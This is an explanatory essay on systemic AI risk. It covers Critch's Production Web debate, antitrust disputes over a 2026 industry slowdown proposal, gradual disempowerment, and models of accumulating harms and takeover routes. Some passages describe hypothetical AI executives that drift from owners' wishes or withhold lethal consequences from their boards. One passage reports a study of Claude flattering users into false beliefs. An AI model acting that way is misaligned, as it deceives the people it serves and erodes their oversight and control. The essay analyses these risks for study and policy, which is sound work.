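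Each firm automates because the 3 it can take from its rival is more than the 2 it loses by adding to the danger. A regulator could remove this incentive by fining each firm 2 for automating. If its rival keeps review, a firm would then earn 5 by automating and 6 by keeping review. If its rival automates, it would earn 0 by automating and 1 by keeping review. Both firms would therefore keep review. Cutting the business a firm can win from 3 to 1 would also work. Critch says that researchers still need to work out what a "tolerable level" of competitive pressure would be. In this example, the pressure is tolerable if the business a firm can win is worth less than 2.

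The fine has to apply to both firms. If A's country imposes it and B's doesn't, A keeps its review and earns 1 while B earns 7. A's country can then raise A's earnings from 1 to 2 by repealing the fine. This is why the strict countries in version 1c give way.

Firms that face the same choice every year have a better chance of keeping review. Each could keep it for as long as the other does, and automate for good if the other stops. A firm that drops review first then earns 7 once and 2 every year afterwards, instead of 6 every year. It comes out ahead only if it values each year's earnings at less than a fifth of the previous year's. This works only if each firm can see what the other is doing and a year's head start doesn't give either a permanent lead. One year might be enough for a permanent lead if the leader's AI can speed up its own improvement.

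### Does the story also need an alignment failure?

Christiano objected that competition doesn't explain how the Production Web story ends. A firm whose AI systems are intent-aligned with its shareholders can still automate completely, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as any rival, because that makes them money. Competition doesn't force the firm to value production for its own sake, so it can still spend the proceeds on whatever the shareholders want. An aligned AI chief executive would explain to the board where things were heading, and if food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had worked to build factories. If it didn't, the AI would be misaligned in the ordinary sense, and the failure to coordinate with other firms wouldn't be the main problem.

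A firm that spends more on looking after people has less to reinvest, but Christiano thinks this matters very little. He estimates that if one investor saves 95% of their income while everyone else saves 99%, that investor's share of the economy will fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the fall is closer to a third.) Keeping people safe at their current standard of living would take only a small part of such an economy. In terms of the payoff example, he thinks a firm can gain almost nothing by neglecting people once AI is well aligned.

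Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. He imagines an automated chief executive that at first meets the board regularly so that the directors can correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the executive to act without them more and more often. It may warn them that its decisions will match their wishes less well, but they tell it to go ahead anyway. Each board wishes the others would stop, but the boards never reach an agreement, and Critch mentions antitrust law when discussing this. He also points out that a number very close to 1 still isn't 1, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The comparison holds only if small errors multiply and nobody corrects them.

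Christiano didn't accept that such a chief executive is aligned. For him, a system that keeps its owners happy with each decision while moving further from what they really want is a central example of misalignment. The disagreement is partly about words. A chief executive that gives an honest warning and then obeys seems to count as intent-aligned, but it stops counting as aligned if it later sees that its actions will kill the directors and carries on without telling them.

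They also disagree about what would happen. Another commenter asked why automated chief executives that foresaw the problem wouldn't negotiate the missing agreement themselves. Critch worries that AI systems will find it easier to cooperate on simple goals, such as higher production, than on human values that are hard to put into words. The parts of rival organisations focused on production could then cooperate and outgrow everything else. Christiano asked for a concrete example, because he couldn't see why American manufacturers would share their know-how with Chinese competitors when they could sell it, and firms that gave it away would do worse. Critch answered that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less, and left a fuller explanation for a later post. His case is weakest here, because the story depends on this cooperation and he hasn't shown why competing firms would choose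 it.

Carl Shulman argued that governments would step in, because the few countries able to force a slowdown would have a strong reason to do so if honest AI advisers told their leaders that they and everyone else were about to die. He thought this would be more like avoiding nuclear war than agreeing on climate policy. He conceded that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but thought they probably wouldn't. Critch was less confident. He saw at least a 10% chance this century that two or more cultures will gradually give up control of their technology until humanity dies out. Both men relied on judgement, since nobody has data on this.

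Rohin Shah suggested that the story would no longer seem very plausible if people fixed either failure, and Critch agreed. This is probably the fairest reading, and it means the Production Web doesn't show that competition alone can destroy a society whose AI systems are well aligned. The remaining disagreements are about how much a firm would lose by staying answerable to people, and whether extra researchers would do more good by making AI systems easier to align or agreements easier to reach.

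### Competition law and the 2026 slowdown proposal

In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies began to discuss in public the kind of bargain that the boards in Critch's story never reach. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the growth of their models' capabilities, and warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. Anthropic had already said that a pause by one company would achieve little. Downes (2026), in a commentary also called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, repeats Anthropic's explanation that such a pause "would change who the front-runner is". In the payoff example, the firm that pauses alone earns 1 while its rival earns 7.

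Amodei knew that talks between rivals could break antitrust law. He wrote that the government need not take part in them but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but didn't think it had to wait for an exemption or new legislation to start work. Within days, OpenAI said it was already working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

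On 18 September, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. Amodei had published his essay on 12 September, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs say this amounted to an illegal agreement to develop AI more slowly than competition would require, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption.

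*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also accept that any company may slow down on its own, but oppose "collective restraint". Their complaint traces the alleged coordination to a statement signed in July by senior employees of several laboratories, who acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Critch would read that sentence as a description of the trap, but the plaintiffs treat it as early evidence of a conspiracy. They haven't proved that there was an agreement, and several executives publicly supporting the same idea may not amount to one.

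The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, said in a speech that he personally thought "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration later dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", or trying to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

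There is some reason to be suspicious of Amodei's call for everyone to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when he made it. A joint slowdown might therefore protect Anthropic's lead as well as the public.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of antitrust experts on such agreements. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the enforcement agencies, such as letters telling companies whether a specific plan would be acceptable. One expert noted that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Another said that regulators should set the rules in advance instead, because developers had already shown that their incentives don't favor safety. At least one was open to an exemption.

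One member of the panel doubted whether agencies or courts may weigh safety against lost competition at all, and cited the Supreme Court's 1978 *Professional Engineers* decision. An engineers' association had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the defence, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the engineers couldn't argue in court that competition itself was harmful.

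The payoff example helps explain why the law is so strict. Two firms that agree to keep prices high are in the same position as A and B, because both gain from restraint and either could gain more by breaking the agreement. The shared gain comes from customers in a price cartel and from avoided harm in a real safety agreement. Executives will describe both as responsible conduct, and a judge who has to tell them apart must estimate a danger that experts still disagree about. A blanket rule against such agreements prevents a lot of ordinary abuse but also blocks the rare agreement that would protect people.

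How much antitrust law blocks cooperation on safety is uncertain. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may discourage laboratories from sharing information or testing models together, even when this is clearly beneficial. But *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller) says that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than arguments for an antitrust waiver suggest. OpenAI's work with its rivals also suggests that the law hasn't stopped more modest cooperation. However, sharing test methods doesn't stop one firm from taking customers by moving faster. An agreement to slow down would change that incentive, but it carries much more legal risk.

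Antitrust law is an obstacle only to a private agreement. Enforcers who are suspicious of a pact between rivals are doing the job that legislators gave them, and Congress could still require every developer to slow down, which would be equivalent to the fine that applies to both firms. But President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and the government has so far declined to impose the slowdown that companies can't safely agree to among themselves. Even a waiver or an American law might leave foreign developers free to continue, which would put the United States in the position of the strict countries in version 1c.

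This dispute gives Critch's argument some support. Leaders of competing companies have said publicly that none of them can achieve much by slowing down alone, and their first attempt to act together led to a lawsuit within a week. But the dispute also counts against the bleakest version of his story, because the leaders said this while governments could still act.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and described voluntary steps that Anthropic was taking alone. Even the plaintiffs say the law allows a company to act alone. If Anthropic keeps its customers while taking such steps, the pressure to race is weaker than Critch supposes, at least for the leading firm.

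## What happens when institutions no longer depend on people

Once the companies in Critch's Production Web have replaced their workers, they no longer need those people for anything. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) see a danger in this even if every AI system does what its operator wants. They argue that economies, cultures and governments have served people fairly well because these institutions couldn't run without people, and that AI could end this dependence.

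### The argument in six steps

Kulveit and colleagues make six claims, which in short are:

1. Economies, cultures and governments mostly produce results that people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly by steering them on purpose, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought.
3. If AI supplies the labour and thought, both kinds of control weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
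4. Where these systems already reward things that harm people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems influence one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If several drift at once, people could lose the power to command resources or influence events, and eventually the means to stay alive.

Most of the argument depends on the second claim. People exercise explicit control deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Implicit control works without anyone intending it. A government that wants tax revenue has a reason to keep its taxpayers healthy and employed, even if its ministers don't care about them. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate implicit control because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

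The two kinds overlap. A strike is deliberate, but it works only because the employer needs the strikers. A vote legally counts whether or not the voter is useful to anyone. Much therefore depends on how much influence votes still have once a government no longer needs the voters.

### What people contribute now

In the economy, people do most of the work and most of the buying. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, so companies that want to grow usually have to offer something people will pay for. People can pay because they earn wages. If AI does the work, less money reaches people as wages, and companies learn less from their purchases about what is worth producing. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to jobs that machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for those jobs as well. Competition pushes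 firms to automate, and they can also copy an AI system cheaply and don't have to pay it a minimum wage. Students and employers who expect AI to take over a task also stop investing in the skill, which makes the switch to AI easier.

Culture also depends on people, because customs and political ideas have always needed human minds to carry them. An idea that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a culture could become, though many harmful ideas have lasted for centuries. If AI systems create ideas and pass them to one another, an idea could spread even while it harms people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users shared its conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text became part of the training data for later models. A few lines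 of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company. This is a very mild case, since Sydney did little harm and people did most of the spreading.

Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed rulers towards more responsive government. States had a reason to build schools when they needed skilled workers, and to extend political rights when they needed a motivated army. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order. With AI, taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages, and machines could do paperwork and policing. A government would then lose less by ignoring its citizens, who could no longer pressure it by refusing to cooperate.

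All this can happen while institutions keep running. Suppose voters elect a party that has promised to bring human staff back to the benefits offices. The votes are counted honestly, and the new minister intends to keep the promise. The department's AI systems report, accurately, that every option would cost billions, and that the money would have to come from AI companies that could move abroad. The minister reopens two offices and drops the rest of the plan. A citizen sues, but the judge rules that the law gives the minister discretion. The judge needs AI to make sense of the law, because AI systems drafted it. The shops are full and prices are low. An election observer, an appeal court and a competition authority would all find nothing wrong, yet the voters got almost nothing they voted for, which is a failure of purpose in the terms used earlier.

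### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, or even get richer, while their share of influence shrinks. The researchers compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more expressive than ever but have little influence in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich.

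If people's share of all spending falls, they could end up able to buy less of some things even while spending more in total. Suppose, as an invented example, that people account for $70 of every $100 spent. The economy then grows tenfold, to $1,000, while people's spending doubles to $140. If the prices of manufactured goods stay the same, people can buy twice as many, although their share of all spending has fallen from 70% to 14%. But nobody can make much more land. If its price rises in line with the whole economy, it costs ten times as much, and people with twice the money can afford only a fifth as much of it. Food and energy would also become more expensive to the extent that they depend on land. People who already own their land and refuse to sell can keep it however high its price rises, so the outcome depends heavily on who owns what at the start.

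Estimates of how likely the extreme outcome is remain guesswork. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand over control and die out as a result, compared with the 10% he had mentioned earlier. If that happened, he expected the last deaths to come in the 2040s.

### States that live on oil

A government could respond to falling wages by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this only shifts the burden to the state. Citizens would depend for their income on a government that no longer depended on them for revenue. Some governments have been in a similar position for decades because they rely on oil revenue.

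Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a state that gets its income from a natural resource instead of from its citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states to show that a state can become more independent of its citizens when it needs them less. On this account, people who pay no tax take less interest in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal.

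Researchers disagree about how strong this effect is. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic, including outside the Middle East. He found some support for the explanation based on taxes, but also for a simpler one, that oil money pays for stronger security forces. However, oil exporters differ from other countries in many ways unrelated to oil, so Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own past. They reported in 2011 that countries hadn't become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources, and many of their calculations suggested that countries had become less so.

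Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil industries that foreign companies had run. Before then, much of the profit never reached the rulers. If this is right, oil money helps rulers avoid democracy when it goes directly to them. The effect of AI would then depend heavily on whether the profits went to governments, a few companies or millions of shareholders. But the finding is mainly about dictatorships that survive, and it doesn't show that new revenue turns established democracies into dictatorships.

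Norway was a democracy when it found oil, and it still is one. But it still taxes wages heavily, so its government has never stopped needing its taxpayers. Norway's example shows that a democracy can safely receive a lot of resource income, but it doesn't show what would happen if that income replaced all other revenue.

AI could also free governments from depending on people in more ways than oil has. Every oil state still needs human soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can desert, strike or leak documents. No country has yet tried to govern without them, so research on oil states can support only the part of the argument about taxes.

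### Labour's share and the missing office jobs

If AI were already making workers less necessary, their share of income might be one of the first things to fall. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports a record low for the United States. The agency's *Business Sector* series (2026) fell again in the third quarter, at an annual rate of 2.9%. On a different measure, workers' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income that quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) notes that 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of that income.

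Most of the decline in labour's share of US national income happened before current AI existed. In *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, Phillips (2026) reports that the share peaked at 66.2% in 1960 and has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010. At least two-thirds of the fall from the peak to 52.8% had therefore happened by the 2010s. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Kulveit and colleagues, who use another data series, say the share stayed near 60% for over a century, so even the normal level depends on the measure.

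Labour's share of income also doesn't measure how much income goes to people rather than machines. When it falls, more of the income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. It could fall to zero in a country where everybody lived well on dividends. Kulveit and colleagues would therefore like to measure AI's share of the economy separately from both labour and capital. Rising wages wouldn't be conclusive either. In a simple model they present, based on work by Korinek and Suh, wages rise through the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete.

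In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has gained 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the shortfall more to employers not hiring people than to layoffs. In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average, but that share hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

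The researchers warn that AI may not explain the whole gap, because interest rates have risen and companies hired heavily during the pandemic. An earlier summary by the Burning Glass Institute, *Rough time for office workers* (2026), dates the first losses in these industries to late 2022. ChatGPT had barely come out by then, so AI can hardly have started the decline, though it may be prolonging it. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among RAISE US's partners. These organizations have a stake in the subject, though it isn't obvious which finding would suit them.

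In the second quarter of 2026, companies' output rose by 1.7% while hours worked rose by only 0.3%, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), which gives AI and better use of existing staff as possible reasons. These figures fit the beginning of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, but they would also fit an ordinary period of rising productivity.

Slow hiring may draw fewer objections than layoffs because the people who miss out on jobs can't tell that they were affected. If a bank hires 40 graduates instead of 60, no one knows which 20 others would have been hired, whereas a factory closure puts hundreds of people out of work on the same day and their representative in Congress hears about it.

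### Could property and law keep people in control?

The best objection to this argument is probably that people could still own the AI companies and elect the governments that regulate them, even if nobody needed human workers. Retired people do little paid work, yet in many democracies they are powerful enough that governments hesitate to cut their pensions. As Christiano argued in reply to Critch, owners whose AI serves them faithfully can live well without falling far behind.

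Kulveit and colleagues cite a historical example from Beren Millidge. England's landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and political power, but lost its position to entrepreneurs because new assets grew much faster than the old ones it owned. But this was relative disempowerment. The aristocrats' descendants didn't starve, partly because the courts continued to protect their property. The entrepreneurs who displaced them were also people, with their own reasons to want secure property rights.

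Korinek and Stiglitz consider a harsher possibility, in which AI that multiplies quickly could compete for resources until people can't afford necessities and might be too weak to defend their property rights. A property right protects its owner only if a court recognises it and somebody enforces the judgment. Today a government that ignored the courts would have to rely on police officers and soldiers who own homes themselves. Pensioners have similar protection, because the people who would have to take away their pensions expect to retire one day. An automated police force would have no personal stake in these protections.

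An automated police force could still obey the law, and might do so more reliably than human officers if its designers made it follow court orders. A government that reprogrammed it to seize people's homes would be staging a coup, and its institutions would no longer be mostly working. Losing the implicit control that people have when institutions depend on them makes a coup easier. That is a serious danger, but a different one from a society that drifts into disaster while following its own rules.

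People could also lose property lawfully. Many countries let the state buy private land for public projects at market price, whether or not the owner wants to sell. Suppose a government uses this power to replace farms with power stations and data centres, which bring in far more revenue. Each farmer receives a fair price and can appeal. After thirty years, people could have a lot of money and much less farmland, the same problem as in the earlier example. Voters could stop this by changing the law, as long as they still elect the legislature and it can still do without the revenue.

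Kulveit and colleagues overstate their case when they claim that social systems have stayed aligned with human interests "only because of the necessity of human participation". Rich countries spend a great deal on people who will never work, such as those with severe disabilities, because people vote for it and believe it is right. So far, this support has existed only in states that need most of their people, and nobody knows whether it would last in a state that didn't. But it is a reason to think that law and custom also protect people independently of the state's need for them.

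### How a government could lose the ability to change course

The story of the imaginary country at the start didn't explain why its ministers couldn't train new staff and take back control in ten years. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, suggests an answer. Policy myopia is the habit of dealing with visible crises and neglecting slow problems, and in Sahoo's account, AI systems that select information for the attention it attracts make it worse. Agencies keep moving their analysts from long-term work to the latest emergency. The analysts lose their skills or leave, so the agencies hand more decisions to AI, which leaves even less work for the remaining experts. Meanwhile, the systems continue to pursue the values their designers built in years earlier, and nobody is left who could argue for changing them.

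Sahoo expresses the loss of skill as an equation. Let C be an agency's capacity to question and change AI recommendations, and D the share of decisions it leaves to AI. Next year's capacity is

C × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused).

Suppose an agency leaves half its decisions to AI. If its experts keep practising, it loses 4% of its remaining capacity each year and still has 54% after 15 years. If they never practise, it loses 13% a year, and only about 12% is left after 15 years. Under these assumptions, practice makes more difference than the amount of delegation.

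Sahoo estimates that a government would reach the point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or in 8 to 50 under other assumptions, and treats the result as robust because every scenario tested has such a point. But the equation contains nothing that can increase capacity, such as hiring or training, so the model assumes much of the irreversibility it is supposed to demonstrate. A more basic problem is that Sahoo's test on the American federal budget uses the wrong total. Sahoo puts spending on prevention in 2007 at $150 billion, or about 86% of all federal spending, but the government spent about $2.7 trillion that year, so the true share would be closer to 5%.

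The mechanism is still plausible, because skills fade without practice and a ministry can't rebuild a profession in a year. People can also check for it, for example by counting how often officials reject an AI recommendation and testing whether they can still do the work when the system is down. To explain a permanent loss of skills, the paper would have to show why a rich, frightened government couldn't pay people to relearn the work.

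### Would AI advisers warn people?

An AI adviser that tries to do what its user wants should warn the user if they are losing control. Carl Shulman relied on such honest advisers when he argued that governments would stop the Production Web. Kulveit and colleagues point out that each system could follow its own instructions while people still lose control of society as a whole. A tax ministry's system, for example, would improve tax collection, but nobody may have asked it about the future of democracy. This objection to Shulman's argument is weak if the systems are intent-aligned in Christiano's sense, because most ministers would want to know and could ask. It is stronger if developers mainly trained the systems to please their users.

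*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how today's assistants behave. The study used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for three problems: conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, those in which users handed over moral judgements, and those in which they handed over important personal decisions. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). In these, Claude typically flattered users by confirming what they already believed, including elaborate stories of persecution. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

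The study can't show whether humanity is losing influence, because it covers individuals, and Sharma and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as a more permanent and structural loss. They suggest the two may be linked, because people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone, and those teams' work may reflect human values less well. They saw only single conversations with one company's assistant, so they usually couldn't tell what users did afterwards. Among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Two of the four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

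Users gave a thumbs-up to risky conversations more often than to conversations in general. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that someone had acted on the advice and regretted it. They were above average when there were signs that someone had come to believe something false, presumably because that person didn't know it was false. A developer who trained an assistant on these ratings alone would discourage it from giving advice that people soon regret, but would also reward it for leaving people with false beliefs they don't notice.

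Developers don't train on raw ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over a user's judgement, and used the scoring model to select from up to 32 answers to each. The selected answers took over the user's judgement about as often as answers picked without the model. On this evidence, the scoring model doesn't push assistants towards telling people what they want to hear, but it does little to make them give unwelcome warnings.

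## How tolerable harms can combine into a catastrophe

Even a society that measures honestly, restrains competition and still depends on human workers could suffer many smaller harms from AI at once, such as more fraud, an election flooded with fake videos, and a hospital that loses its computers for a week. People have lived through each of these before. Several researchers think such harms could together cause a collapse that no single harm could, mostly because they wear out the institutions that deal with harm.

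### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes two routes to an AI catastrophe. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Her main example is a thought experiment in which someone tells a superintelligent AI to make paperclips and it takes over the world's resources to make more of them. An accumulative risk builds up from many smaller disruptions, which gradually weaken society until some further event causes an irreversible collapse.

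Harm also spreads differently on the two routes. The paperclip maker can reach power grids, factories and markets almost at once, and each resource it seizes helps it seize the next. On the accumulative route, many separate AI systems each disturb one part of society, such as the labour market or the news, and these disturbances then make one another worse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

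She illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER" after the harms it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack infrastructure. Then a cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people riot. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, while faults in AI systems spread to hospitals and communications. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and each country is too busy with its own crisis to help the others.

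The story shows how one harm could make another worse, but it is a weak test of Kasirzadeh's hypothesis that once society is fragile enough, a "modest perturbation" could bring it down. An attack that blacks out three continents isn't modest, and it might cause a disaster in a healthy society too. A more convincing story would end with an event that people today would recover from within a week. Many institutions in the story also fail in familiar ways. For example, companies resist the taxes that would have paid for a basic income, and governments spy on their own citizens.

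Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Tighter connections explain why a collapse might spread, but not why it would last, since the world economy recovered from the pandemic. She accepts that researchers still need to simulate how the harms interact, and she doesn't try to locate the critical thresholds.

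The distinction is still useful because many safety rules are designed to catch a single bad event. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that everyday use of AI can cause harm through repetition and feedback even if no single event clearly breaks a requirement. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that a prominent model of how humanity might survive AI is too simple. The distinction also affects who has to act. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual loss of control as an unintended result of many agents' actions, and concludes that much of the work of managing the risk would fall to those who bring AI into society and provide for the people AI displaces.

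### The polycrisis model

A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales sets out his version of the argument in clearer steps than Kasirzadeh does. He starts by assuming that, over the coming decades, power remains spread among many people and human institutions, that change is fast but slow enough for people to keep up with the help of AI tools, and that nobody builds an insatiable agent like the paperclip maker. He uses these assumptions, without defending them, to set aside the usual stories of sudden takeover and ask whether things could still go terribly wrong.

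He then makes three claims:

1. **Harms:** AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm.
2. **Interaction:** Together, these harms will be much worse than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. **Catastrophe:** The combined harm will be large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

The first claim is the easiest to accept. Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, falling wages and concentrated wealth, and the claim is true even if only some of these occur. He called AI's hacking abilities rudimentary when he finished the paper in February 2025, and they have improved a great deal since.

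The model depends most on the second claim. Without it, nobody would have reason to expect a catastrophe unless one of the harms was large enough by itself. Bales supports the claim with four ways in which harms could weaken a society's ability to respond. Inequality can produce a frustrated group that wants to overthrow the elite, and the conflict weakens the state. A series of emergencies can use up money, staff and patience, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people can protect themselves, for example by going to a private hospital when an accident shuts a public one, so those with the most power to fix a problem may hardly notice it. Disinformation can prevent people from agreeing on what the problem is.

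All four are believable, and each has some historical evidence. But Bales shows only that harms can weaken the response, and sometimes they strengthen it. Covid exhausted hospitals, but it also led governments to pay for vaccines that scientists developed in record time. Bales acknowledges that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that reduces other harms too. He sets such cases aside to focus on the worst scenarios. That is a reasonable way to build a threat model, but we can't learn from the paper how likely the bad interactions are to outweigh the good ones.

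The third claim has the least support, and Bales acknowledges that his three routes to catastrophe are speculative. In the first, a few people or states gain extreme power and keep it. In the second, people hand most decisions to AI systems that compete on behalf of narrow groups, much as in gradual disempowerment. In the third, a weakened society fails to stop an AI takeover that a healthy one would have resisted. The first route doesn't fit easily with the rest of the model, because a lasting dictatorship needs a strong state and the harms are supposed to weaken states. Bales suggests in a footnote that a state might weaken first, allowing a coup, which is possible but adds another uncertain step. The third route somewhat strengthens existing arguments that AI could take over, but it still depends on them.

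### A model of damage and repair

In *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argue that people may fail to stop worsening damage because some threats destroy the ability to respond to them. They call this process a disempowerment spiral. HIV, for example, attacks the immune system that would otherwise fight it, and patients can then die of infections that a healthy body would survive. In a society, a spiral could weaken people's ability to understand a problem, act on it or cooperate. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt expect the point of no return to come well before the final collapse, though they admit they have no tight argument that most existential risks follow this pattern.

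A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how this could happen. Let D be the damage to a society, from 0 (none) to 100 (so much that nobody can repair anything). AI adds *a* units of new damage each year. Institutions repair

0.4 × D × (1 − D/100)

units a year. When there is little damage, there is little to repair. As damage grows, institutions repair more of it, up to 10 units a year when D is 50. Beyond that, the damage to the institutions themselves matters more, and repair falls.

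If *a* is 9, damage rises until it reaches about 34, where repair also equals 9, and then stays there. If *a* is 11, repair can never keep up, because it peaks at 10. Damage reaches 100 in about 40 years:

| Year | Damage | Repair per year | Net growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 8 | 35 | 9.1 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| 32 | 65 | 9.1 | 1.9 |
| 40 | 100 | 0 | 11 |

For 24 of the 40 years, damage stays between 35 and 65 units and society looks fairly stable. Damage grows by only 1 or 2 units a year, which is easy to miss if the measurements are rough. Institutions are doing more repair than ever and fix at least 83% of each year's new damage. Growth starts to speed up in year 20, but an analyst in year 15 would have seen it slow every year since the start and might reasonably have predicted that damage was about to level off.

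A remedy can also become too weak long before institutions fail completely. Suppose a government can cut new damage from 11 units a year to 9. If it acts in year 20, repair exceeds new damage and society slowly recovers. But once accumulated damage passes 66 units, shortly after year 32, repair falls below 9 units a year and the same measure only slows the decline. Institutions still have 90% of their peak capacity at that point, and complete failure is more than seven years away.

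The model also supports Kasirzadeh's idea that a smaller shock can bring down a fragile society. When *a* is 9, damage settles at 34 and the point of no return is 66, so a sudden shock has to add 32 units to push the society past it. When *a* is 9.9, damage settles at 45 and the point of no return is 55, so a shock of just over 10 is enough. A tenth more new damage therefore reduces the shock a society can survive by about two-thirds.

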